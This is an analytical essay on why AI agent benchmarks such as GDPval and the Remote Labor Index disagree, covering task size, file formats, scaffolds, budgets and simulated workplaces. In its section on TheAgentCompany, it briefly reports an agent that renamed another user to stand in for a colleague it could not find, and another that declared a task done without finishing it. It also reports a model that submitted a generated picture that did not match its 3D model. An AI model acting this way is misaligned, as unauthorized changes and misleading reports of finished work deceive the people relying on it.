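The apartment project requires roughly 30 files, including bathroom designs, furniture layouts and technical plans. According to Brand and Burnham, the freelancer reported spending 22 hours on it. The earbud project took 60 hours but requires only five clips and 3D models of the earbuds and case. Arranging *Singing in the Rain* for a specified list of instruments took 30 hours and produced a single piece of music.

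The apartment project is also demanding because its files describe the same rooms. The lighting, electrical outlet and floor finish plans must all fit the furniture layout. If the designer moves a wall or a door, all of these documents may have to change. Four plans and a layout make ten pairs of documents that could contradict each other, while ten documents would make 45. A person may need only a few minutes to correct each plan, so the hours can understate how much the worker has to keep consistent.

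Most GDPval tasks involve few files. The median task has one input file and requires one output file, and at least three-quarters of the tasks require no more than one output file. Some require more, including one with 36. A single file can also have many parts that must agree, such as a financial report whose totals have to match its charts and text.

Task size could therefore explain some of the gap, especially because one missing or contradictory part can fail a whole freelance project. There is little direct evidence, since neither team reports success by number of files. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies in 14.8% of AI deliverables. Fixing those inconsistencies would have raised the pass rate by at most about 15 points, and many of these deliverables probably had other faults. Incomplete deliverables were more common, but an agent can leave a job unfinished even when it involves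 only one file.

A better test would vary the size of a single job. Researchers could give one group of agents the finished furniture layout and ask only for the apartment's lighting plan, and ask another group for the full set of drawings. If the first group's lighting plans were good and the second group's were poor, the size of the job would be the cause. If both groups' lighting plans were equally poor, the cause would be the agents' difficulty with drawing plans.

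## Kinds of work and file formats

Many kinds of work, such as drawing plans, are common in the Remote Labor Index and rare in GDPval. If AI is good at reports and bad at 3D models, it will score higher on a test made up mostly of reports than on one made up mostly of 3D models, even if the tasks are equally long and the judges equally strict. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, cites task content as one reason for the conflicting results. It adds that earlier experiments with freelancers had found larger effects of AI, but in writing and research, which are only a small part of freelance work.

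### What the two tests contain

GDPval's outputs are typically Microsoft Office files, according to Brand and Burnham. The Decoder reports that PDFs, Excel spreadsheets and a mixed group of other formats make up more than 80% of the deliverables. About two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one input file, and the average task has 1.9 input files and 1.5 output files. Some tasks involve photos, video, audio or CAD (computer-aided design) files, but GDPval excludes work that needs proprietary software, which rules out a lot of professional design and engineering.

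The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, leans toward design, media and games. Of the 22 Upwork categories that Mazeika and colleagues list for the final set (the paper counts 23), 13 are of this kind, including animation, illustration and interior design. Eight are closer to office work, such as management consulting, market research, translation and contract law, and one is web development. Six of the seven largest groups are also creative: video, CAD, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Music composition makes up about 6% of the index, or roughly 14 projects. Scale Labs says the deliverables come in dozens of file types.

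The contrast comes partly from the lists the two teams started with. OpenAI used O*NET, which describes the continuing duties of people in long-term jobs. Mazeika and colleagues considered O*NET but rejected it because even its most detailed activities are as generic as "Retrieve information from electronic sources". Companies presumably also hire freelancers for work they need too rarely to employ someone to do it. For example, a shop may write its own weekly sales report but hire a freelancer for the one product animation it needs each year.

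To compare the tests directly, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort the briefs into three groups: software engineering, research and writing, and everything else. A brief counted as software or writing only if those skills were enough to do the whole job, so running simulations and writing up the results went into the third group, as did drawing an existing building. They concluded that earlier benchmarks consist mainly of software, research and writing, while freelance work is much more varied. However, they based their picture of freelance work on the names of Upwork's categories, which don't show how many jobs of each kind clients order.

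### Plain text and polished pages

GDPval's own results vary by file type. The Decoder published these win rates from a chart by Patwardhan and colleagues, but gave GPT-5's rate for only three of the five groups.

| Deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | – |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint | 48% | – |
| Other | 50% | 49% |

Language models do worst on plain-text tasks, which is odd. According to The Decoder, layout probably influences the graders. A model can score points with a tidy slide or a clear table even when the content is no better, and it loses that advantage in plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. The professionals in those occupations may be harder to beat.

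Claude and GPT-5 did the same tasks within each file type, so comparing them helps a little in separating the effect of file type from that of occupation. Claude was 9 points ahead of GPT-5 on spreadsheets and 8 points behind on plain text. The choice of occupations can't produce that reversal, but it is consistent with graders caring about appearance, since GPT-5 made more formatting errors than Claude and slightly fewer factual ones. Both models also did much worse on plain text than on the other formats, and the occupations could explain that.

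Graders are supposed to care about appearance, since clutter makes a slide worse. Patwardhan and colleagues list structure, style and aesthetics among the things experts consider. Formatting would distort the score only if it led graders to miss a wrong total or a weak argument. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same content into a plain and a polished layout, planting an error in the polished one, and seeing which version graders preferred.

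The plain-text rates are also based on very few tasks. Claude's overall rate was 47.6%. If the rates by file type count ties in the same way, plain text made up at most about 7% of the deliverables, or about 15 tasks, even if Claude reached 50% on everything else. Claude's overall rate would have been only about 31% if half the tasks had been in plain text.

The "other" group would be the most useful for explaining the gap, because it would include video, audio and CAD files. Both models did best in this group, but it presumably also includes Word documents, which have no row of their own. The 50% may therefore be weak evidence of how well AI handles unusual formats such as 3D models.

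### How the freelance projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in roughly 400 evaluations into four types.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | Videos cut short, missing source files |
| Technical or file faults | 17.6% | Corrupt or empty files, unusable formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes between views |

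The shares add up to 113.7% because a deliverable could have several faults. If each had at least one, no more than about 14% had two or more. This is surprisingly few for such weak work, perhaps because evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw, such as missing files, without assessing the rest. Fixing the recorded fault would not necessarily have produced a pass.

Broken files seem to be more common on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. On GDPval, formatting errors and unusable files accounted for only 3.5% to 9.0% of samples, depending on the model, even though that category includes more than broken files. The comparison is rough because OpenAI gave each sample only one label and left some blank. But the difference would make sense if AI models are worse at correctly exporting long videos or CAD drawings than spreadsheets.

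Agents succeeded at some creative work and some office work. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. They also did well at making adverts and logos, writing reports, and collecting data from the web. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed a project that called for an interactive dashboard on the World Happiness Report, where selecting a country on a shaded map highlights it on a second chart, and vice versa.

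These examples show what agents could do, but not how often. The six agents in the launch results had about 25 passes between them, and several may be on the same project. Without knowing how many audio projects the agents attempted, nobody can tell whether they were good at audio or just passed a few easy jobs.

### A ring and a bathroom

For the ring with the marquise-cut stone, the client wanted a 3D model and pictures made from it. Rendering software calculates a picture from the shapes, materials and lights in a model, so the rose-gold and yellow-gold pictures show the same ring. A jeweller can also work from the model. An image generator can produce a convincing picture of a gold ring in seconds, but it works from a description or another picture, and nothing ensures that the result matches the model.

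An agent doing the job properly has to take the dimensions from the client's specification table, replace the stone, and reshape the setting to hold a stone with two pointed ends. It then has to give the metal the right colour, light the scene and render it. The Center for AI Safety published the pictures and 3D models from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alongside the professional's. The crude prongs on Fable 5's ring were noticeable only on closer inspection.

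The bathroom task is harder because the agent starts from a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements instead of a finished object. The toilet must hang on the wall in a marked position. Each of the three designs needs several views, including one from above, and a separate drawing must give the toilet's horizontal dimensions for installation. If the views and the drawing all come from one accurate 3D model, they will largely agree.

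GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make the picture of the design instead of rendering it from the model. A client might have approved the design based on the picture and only later found that the model was unusable. This deliverable fits at least two of the fault types, since the model was poor and the picture did not match it.

The Center for AI Safety found that the newer Claude models produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and that Fable 5 was the best of the three. It also found that their animation was smoother and followed the voice-over better in a 60-second advert for a tree-care company, for which the client had supplied only the voice recording. Even so, the Center did not consider Fable 5's ring, bathroom or advert acceptable as finished work.

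### Why looking at the result is hard

An agent can check most of a spreadsheet by reading it, because the cells contain text and numbers. It can recalculate the totals and compare them with the brief. A 3D model is also a file of numbers, mainly the positions of points and the surfaces between them, but the agent can't easily tell from coordinates that a prong looks clumsy. It has to open the model in a program such as Blender, turn it around and zoom in on the setting. If it notices the clumsy prong, it must work out which surfaces to change, change them and look again.

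An agent working on a game has to play it. An agent working on an animation has to follow movement and sound together, because a single frame won't show that the picture runs half a second behind the voice.

Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially in architecture, game development and web development. The same weakness led the Center for AI Safety's automated judge to pass bad work.

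Agents can often build a 3D model or edit a video by writing code instead of using a mouse, but someone still has to look at the result. This may explain why creative projects appear among both the successes and the failures. An agent can separate vocals from music by running a dedicated program, and it can make an advert with one or two requests to an image generator. Neither job needs much inspection if the tool works well. AI also writes code well, yet agents produced browser games with amateurish graphics because writing the code was only part of the job.

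GDPval's office files need some visual checking too, and instructions that included such checks were among the changes that raised GPT-5's win rate. But a model can still get a report's words and figures right without looking at it, while it has little chance of producing a good bathroom design that way.

### Work that the designers left out

Some of the index's exclusions probably lowered its scores. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that their web-based viewer could not easily show, such as back-end development (code that runs on a server, out of the user's sight). They also excluded desktop and mobile application categories. The viewer can open Photoshop files, CAD drawings and many kinds of 3D model, so the restriction removed software, where AI is strong, and kept much of the design work, where it is weak. The researchers also dropped projects in proprietary formats that they could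 neither display nor convert, so the restriction did not favour design completely.

The Remote Labor Index includes almost no writing work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded three of Upwork's four writing categories, including content writing, and the final set has no projects from the fourth, editing and proofreading. Leaving out work that AI can already do makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it also lowers AI's score.

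In GDPval, experts preferred the professional's plain text to the AI's in most comparisons, and Claude's win rate for plain text was 14%. If the Remote Labor Index had included an additional 40 writing projects, a hypothetical number, and Manus had passed them at that rate, its score would have risen from 2.5% to only about 4%. Passing half of them would have raised its score to 9.3%, but GDPval's results give a reason to doubt that Manus would have done so.

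The Remote Labor Index left out writing because AI was already good at it, while GDPval's graders thought AI was worse at plain text than at anything else. These judgments can both be right, because a client who wants a cheap product description may be happy with competent prose, but an expert comparing two texts will notice which one an experienced professional wrote. GDPval's plain-text tasks may also be very different from the content writing that people buy on Upwork.

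Other exclusions probably helped the AI. The index leaves out customer service, project management and photography, and an agent would have struggled with much of that work or been unable to do it. GDPval excludes tasks that require proprietary software, which probably also helped AI by removing some of the design and engineering tasks most like the index's projects. The two tests therefore differ more in content than the occupations and freelance markets they represent.

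### How far the mix can move a score

This table shows how the mix of work affects a single AI's overall success rate when its success rate on each kind of work stays the same. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of work | AI's success rate | Share of office-heavy test | Share of design-heavy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 50% | 85% | 15% |
| Web code and data | 40% | 10% | 15% |
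| 3D, video, audio and graphics | 2% | 5% | 70% |
| **Overall score** | | **46.6%** | **14.9%** |

The AI's score falls by 32 points although its abilities are the same. At launch, the best scores on the two real tests were 45 points apart, so a difference in the mix of work could plausibly explain most of the gap. None of the other differences examined so far could easily explain as much of it.

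But 14.9% is six times the best launch score on the index. The mix of work could explain the whole gap only if the index contained hardly any office-like work. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval and passed six index projects. If it had succeeded at the same rate on the index's office-like projects, the index would contain only eight or nine of them, even if all six passes came from that group. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives about ten.

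The index has eight office-like categories with at least one project in each, so a total of eight or nine such projects is barely possible. It seems more likely that there were more, and that GPT-5.2 did worse on them than on GDPval's tasks. Some of these projects may also be less like office work than their categories suggest, since one listed under language tutoring or market research could still require audio, video or an elaborate graphic.

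The Remote Labor Index's pass rates by category, together with the number of projects in each, would largely settle how much of the disagreement comes from the mix of work. Demographers compare death rates in a young country and an old one by applying each country's death rate at each age to the same population, which removes the effect of age structure. Researchers could similarly apply the index's pass rates for each kind of work to GDPval's mix. They would have to sort both sets of tasks by what the worker has to produce, because Upwork categories and O*NET occupations do not match.

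The most useful single figure would be GPT-5.5's pass rate on Remote Labor Index projects that require only documents, spreadsheets or slides. If the kind of work explains the gap, this rate should be close to the model's 84.9% on GDPval. If it is close to the model's 6.25% on the whole index, something else must explain the gap. Twenty such projects would be enough to tell which is true, since the model would pass about 17 in the first case and about one in the second.

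## Tools, time and budget given to the agent

How well an agent does any kind of work also depends on the set-up researchers give it, which includes its scaffold and software, its limits on time and money, and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. A model that could build a decent bathroom in the 3D program Blender will still fail if the computer doesn't have Blender, or if time runs out before the image has rendered. Brand and Burnham think the first round of tests on the Remote Labor Index probably understated what the models could do. If so, some of the gap with GDPval comes from the set-ups rather than from differences in the work.

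### One model in two scaffolds

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, which compares models in common scaffolds, first measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 42% in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The team then reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher in Claude Code, but the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent. The team is unsure why. The newer models may be tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weak models and hinder strong ones.

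A scaffold can change how a model does a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got 41% of its answers from text printed by a paper's unmodified code and 3% from looking at a finished chart. In CORE-Agent, it got 21% from printed text and 31% from charts.

Scores on software benchmarks also vary with the scaffold, though mostly by less. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% or 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, depending on the scaffold. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its range for later Claude models is narrower, 73.2% to 77.6%, but mixes Opus 4 with Opus 4.5, so it is weak evidence that stronger models depend less on their scaffold.

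Some reported differences are partly due to chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on simulated retail customer service by 27 points. That was a difference of four tasks out of 15, each attempted once, and chance alone could account for a difference of about two tasks.

Scaffolds can also change which model scores highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when ranking the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on the hard version of CORE-Bench, where higher values mean closer agreement. Even when two scaffolds rank models the same way, the models' absolute scores can differ, and the comparison between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index depends on absolute scores.

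Some leaderboards now list the set-up next to the score. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of professional workflows, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 43.4% of tasks, but Opus took 177 hours in total and Kimi took 61.

### What the freelance agents had to work with

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested agents on the Remote Labor Index in three kinds of set-up. Manus and ChatGPT agent ran as finished products with their makers' own tools. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from a command line in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated a Linux desktop using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and could also edit files and run commands. GPT-5 attempted the projects in both the OpenHands and desktop set-ups.

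The command-line agents could use other AI models to make pictures, speech and video, and their instructions were to do so whenever a project needed it. The videos therefore had the video generator's faults, such as garbled lettering, however capable the agent was. The desktop ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, and according to Brand and Burnham its first version came with little relevant software. Desktop sessions ended after an hour by default.

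Scale Labs gives a limit of $30 per project, but the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate and no agent reached the limit, so a larger budget by itself would have changed nothing.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety described a much more generous set-up.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Finished product, command line or desktop agent | Claude Code or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), with desktop control added |
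| Software | Little relevant software on the desktop; media generators on the command line | Over 30 professional applications |
| Time per project | One hour by default on the desktop | Up to 24 hours |
| Graphics processor | – | One Nvidia A100 where needed |
| Money per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review of the work | Extra checking instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Separate critic agent |

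The applications include Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. The graphics processor speeds up jobs such as rendering and video encoding, which could otherwise take up much of the time. The models run at high reasoning effort.

The Center added the critic because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. A worker agent produces a deliverable, then the critic, a second agent, opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker revises, and the cycle repeats until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. This gives the agents a reason to spend their budget. The Center reports that the loop improves results but doesn't say by how much.

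This is still much less than a freelancer gets from a client. The critic has no information about the job beyond the brief, so it can flag a missing file but can't supply a preference the client never stated. It probably also has trouble inspecting files, as the automated judge does. GPT-5.5 produced its malformed bathroom model in this set-up, so either the critic accepted it or the budget ran out before the worker had fixed it.

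### Better models or better set-ups?

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8%, or from 6 projects to 38. No one has published scores for the same model in both the 2025 and 2026 set-ups, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, but breaking the rise into steps narrows the range of possible answers.

| Step | Extra projects passed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
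| Manus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | Model, scaffold, software and time |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 1 | Model and scaffold |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 | 10 | Model, scaffold, budget and critic |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 18 | Model and dollar budget |

The last step accounts for 18 of the 32 extra projects, and the two models compared in that step both ran in Claude Code with the same software, time limit and critic. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but it costs more per token, and the Center set both limits so that few projects would reach them. Most of those 18 are therefore probably due to the better model.

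The other 14 are harder to attribute to a cause. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 already had the extra software and longer time limit but passed only nine projects, so software and time alone seem to have made little difference. The larger jump came with Opus 4.8, when the critic, the bigger budget and a newer model were all introduced together, and any of these could have caused it.

The split also depends on which change one counts first. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 a great deal and made Opus 4.1 worse. If the 2026 set-up likewise helps strong models more than weak ones, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 would have been smaller in the old set-up.

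The closest thing to a controlled test is GPT-5's two attempts in 2025. It passed four projects from the command line and two on the desktop, with nearly identical Elo scores of 436.7 and 431.6. The desktop brought no visible benefit, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models could not yet make full use of one. But both set-ups were early, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done with a well-stocked desktop and a critic.

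Running GPT-5 in the 2026 set-up would show this directly. At the limit of $50 per project, 240 projects would cost at most $12,000 in model fees. Grading them would take about 140 hours in total if three evaluators each spent the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes on every project. Running Fable 5 in the 2025 set-up would complete the comparison.

### GDPval's experiments with prompts and effort

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5 on GDPval at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both models did better at higher effort.

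GDPval's prompt with general formatting instructions for GPT-5 also included a checking routine. The model had to render every page or slide as an image and inspect it, run automatic checks for faults such as blank pages, compare the deliverable with the brief, and open the final files to make sure they worked. If it found a fault, it had to fix it and repeat the checks.

| GPT-5 on GDPval | Before | After |
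|---|---|---|
| Agents that inspected their deliverables visually | 15% | 97% |
| PDFs with stray black squares | Over half | None |
| PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors | 86% | 64% |

The black squares probably came from unusual characters, such as a non-standard hyphen that the prompt banned. A rule can completely remove a fault like that. Slide layout errors were harder to fix. Nearly all the agents now looked at their work, but almost two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors, so the agents either missed them or couldn't correct them. Errors that are missed or can't be corrected also limit how much a critic can improve a 3D model.

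Patwardhan and colleagues credit the prompt with GPT-5's 5-point gain in win rate, but they also changed the scaffold in two ways at the same time and don't give separate results for each change. They let the agent fetch material from the web, and they added best-of-four sampling. In this method, the model does the whole task four times, and a GPT-5 judge looks at the brief, the input files and the four deliverables and picks the one to submit.

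In theory, best-of-four sampling could help enormously. If GPT-5 wins or ties 39% of the time, its four attempts are independent and the judge always recognises a winner, then

chance of submitting a winner = 1 − (1 − 0.39)⁴ ≈ 86%

The actual gain was a small fraction of that, even with the prompt's help. One reason must be that the attempts aren't independent. A model that misunderstands a brief once will probably misunderstand it all four times, leaving the judge nothing better to choose. The judge also makes mistakes, and choosing at random would give no benefit.

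Some of this checking has since become part of the models' normal behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on GDPval tasks in its own scaffold and found that Opus 4.6 looked at images of its work more often and used 30% to 60% more tokens. In 2025 OpenAI had to prompt GPT-5 to check its work this way, so an improvement that first came from the set-up can later appear as an improvement in the model.

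### How much of the gap a better set-up could close

The agent set-ups used in 2025 suited GDPval's tasks better than the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. OpenAI's models had over 100 Python packages, including ones for the Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that most GDPval tasks require. An agent on the Remote Labor Index might need to animate a product or build a 3D model of a ring, and the tools for such work were poor or missing.

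GPT-5.5's result gives a rough idea of how much the change in set-up mattered. It passed 15 projects in the 2026 set-up, compared with GPT-5's four in 2025. If GPT-5 would have done no better than GPT-5.5 in the new set-up, the change would have added at most 11 projects to GPT-5's result, or 4.6 points of the 37-point gap between its two scores. Allowing for luck in GPT-5.5's result raises that limit to about 8 points.

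The scaffold changes on other benchmarks lead to a similar answer. The table assumes that each change would multiply GPT-5's odds of success by the same factor as it did on the other benchmark, and applies that factor to GPT-5's 1.7%. This is more reasonable than adding the same number of points, such as the 36 that Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench, because a model that fails nearly every task has few near misses that a better scaffold could turn into successes.

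| Change of scaffold | Scores | Odds multiplied by | GPT-5 on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | 42% to 78% | 4.9 | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software tasks | 33.6% to 53.6% | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% to 55.4% | 1.5 | 2.4% |

Even the largest of these changes would close only 6 points of the 37-point gap with GDPval. A better set-up would also have raised the GDPval score, as OpenAI's 5-point gain shows, which would offset some of that effect. The set-up matters much more to anyone who used the 2025 scores to judge how much freelance work AI could do, because the same change would more than quadruple GPT-5's score on the index.

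Manus's results are further evidence that the set-up doesn't explain most of the gap. Manus was a commercial product with its own tools, so the shortcomings of the researchers' scaffolds didn't affect it, yet it passed only six projects. Two later versions, Manus 1.5 and Manus 1.6 Max, passed six and seven.

These estimates assume the 2026 set-up is close to the best the models could have had, but it may not be. It still runs on Linux, so the agents use GIMP and FreeCAD where many professionals would use Photoshop and Fusion 360. An agent trained for months on one 3D program, the way coding agents are trained on code, might do much better at the ring task than a general model that has to use 30 applications.

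## Simulated workplaces compared with commissioned jobs

The Remote Labor Index's use of real jobs does not explain its low scores well, although it is a simpler explanation than file types or tools. In most cases a client paid for the work, and nobody designed the job with an AI in mind. If that kept scores low, agents should do about as badly on other paid freelance jobs and much better in workplaces that researchers have invented, but neither prediction holds up well.

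### Other paid freelance work

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025, eight months before the Remote Labor Index came out. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent research, it has over 1,400 freelance software tasks from Upwork, together priced at more than $1 million. In some tasks the model writes code, for anything from a minor bug fix to a new feature worth $32,000. In others it acts as the manager and picks the best of several technical proposals.

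OpenAI graded the coding tasks with end-to-end tests, which run the finished software to check that it works correctly. Experienced engineers had verified each test three times. For the management tasks, the correct answer was the proposal the original manager chose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, for estimated earnings of $403,000. This figure somewhat overstates the model's ability because it includes the management tasks, in which the model only had to choose a proposal and even a random choice would sometimes match the manager's.

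These scores are out of date, but they count against the idea that AI fails at paid work because it is paid. The share of paid coding jobs that a 2024 model passed was ten times the share of the index's projects that Manus passed in 2025. The coding jobs weren't obviously smaller. SWE-Lancer's jobs average roughly $700, compared with $632.60 for the index's projects, and each set includes at least one job worth over $20,000. The two sets differ more in the kind of work and the scoring. SWE-Lancer is all software, which AI does well and which makes up little of the index, and code can pass an automatic test even if the software's maintainers would reject it.

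Upwork's own benchmark, *UpBench*, covers a wider range of paid work. Upwork's researchers deliberately chose simple, well-defined jobs. All 322 had already been completed, and each had a fixed price, a single milestone and a verified payment. Experienced freelancers checked that each job post and its attachments contained everything needed. They then wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Freelancers also graded the AI's work, which had to meet every critical and important criterion for the job to count as complete.

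The agents had a very basic scaffold that let them read text attachments and save files but not search the web. On the first attempt, before any expert feedback, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of the jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. GPT-5 and Gemini did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, even though they had better tools there.

Several choices by Upwork's researchers help explain the difference. They selected simple jobs, and none of their eight categories is design, video or audio, which make up much of the index. They also gave the agent the grading criteria along with the job, whereas the index's agents get only the brief.

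The criteria set a different standard. Upwork tells the freelancers to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality" in the criteria, because graders can't verify them quickly, and tells graders to judge only compliance with the contract. Under those rules, Fable 5's ring might have passed despite its crude prongs. The graders also had no professional's deliverable to compare with the AI's work. *UpBench* acknowledges that meeting such criteria isn't the same as winning a client's acceptance, which also depends on taste, polish and communication.

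Even under identical rules, results varied widely by type of work. GPT-5 completed 53% of the web, mobile and software jobs, 30% of the engineering and architecture jobs, and 7% of the sales and marketing jobs. Part of that spread is due to the scaffold, since many of the sales jobs involve finding potential customers, which is hard without the web. Some categories also have fewer than 20 jobs. To learn how much each choice contributed, Upwork would have to rerun the same jobs with the criteria hidden, or have its graders compare the results with the freelancers' original work.

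### An invented software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software start-up with its own chat service, file storage, code repository and project tracker. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the employees, each of whom has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. An agent can message them, and some tasks require this because the instructions leave out something that a colleague knows. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours making the 175 tasks, which cover software, project management, finance, personnel and administration. The benchmark *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses this environment because its authors think it approximates real applications more closely than other benchmarks do.

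Each task has several checkpoints worth a certain number of points. Programs check most of them, and an AI judge checks those that need interpretation. The main result is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. A second score gives partial credit:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

The best of the original models completed 24.0% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added later, completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit. It therefore earned only about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it didn't complete, so it typically fell well short of finishing them.

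Some failures could only have come up in a workplace with other people. In one task, an agent asked a colleague called Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex named someone on the frontend team, but the agent considered the task finished without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed on the chat service, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name.

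Agents did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, although most people would find the office tasks easier. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to training data, because code is plentiful online and companies keep their administrative files private. The office tasks also required agents to collect information from several people and to work in a web-based office suite, where one scaffold repeatedly failed to close a welcome message. GDPval's office tasks don't require agents to do either.

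### Cluttered files and strict criteria

Mercor's *APEX-Agents* benchmark simulates a project's files and software in more detail but has no simulated colleagues. To build it, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) assigned professionals to teams, gave them roles such as partner or associate, and had each team carry out an invented project over five to ten days. One expert played the customer. The teams' emails, research, spreadsheets, reports and slides became the "world" in which an agent works. There are 33 worlds, with an average of 166 files each.

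The professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only with the files and applications in a world. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using the implied share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from a particular set of annual accounts. The answer will be wrong if the agent opens the wrong version of either file. In 88% of the tasks, the agent only has to send a message, so these tasks involve much less layout and presentation than GDPval's.

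An AI judge checks an average of about four criteria per task, and the agent must meet all of them. The judge agreed with experts' grades on 98.5% of individual criteria. At the benchmark's launch, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest with 24.0%, but its lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 23.0%, was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but Vidgen and colleagues found no clear sign that it favoured its own work.

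Agents were also inconsistent. Each one attempted every task eight times, and GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest share of tasks completed correctly on all eight attempts, at only 13.4%.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) based *JobBench* on a survey in which over 1,500 workers had rated how much they would like to hand each of their duties over to AI. They picked 35 occupations with high ratings and large total wages, and wrote 130 tasks around the duties workers wanted to hand over. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against reference material. In a GDPval task for reporters, the agent receives a packet of sources and must produce an edited article. In the equivalent JobBench task, the agent must compare water-quality data from different years with official guidance, find the places that exceeded the limits, and identify the communities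 most at risk.

JobBench has about 36 yes-or-no criteria per task, which Li and colleagues arrange in chains that follow an expert's reasoning. An agent earns the points for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it, so it gets no credit for a correct figure that it reached by the wrong method. Its score on a task is

score = total weight of the chains passed ÷ total weight of all chains

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code had the highest average score, 45.9%, among 36 combinations of model and scaffold on the 65 harder tasks. The score is the share of available credit earned, so Claude could have reached it without finishing a single task perfectly. It is therefore more comparable to Gemini 3 Flash's average of 39.5% of criteria on APEX-Agents than to that model's headline score of 24.0%.

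GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval and 38.9% on JobBench's harder tasks, but these scores are not directly comparable, although Li and colleagues use them to present JobBench as much harder. GDPval's score is a win-or-tie rate, while JobBench's is a share of credit that a professional might not earn in full either. GPT-5.4 took 2.4 times as long per task on JobBench as on GDPval, which is better evidence that JobBench's work is more demanding.

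### Real projects and customers' workflows with automatic checks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines features of commissioned work and simulation. The researchers asked experts to submit projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Engineers rebuilt each project as a task on a virtual computer with the necessary software and a program to score the result. Scoring by program limits which projects can be included. The researchers would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters but would accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy's maps and characters with the original's.

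When the benchmark launched in June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had the best overall result, with full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. No combination of model and scaffold completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro later reached 43.4%, but on a version with 122 tasks. In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure, but did not give either model's score.

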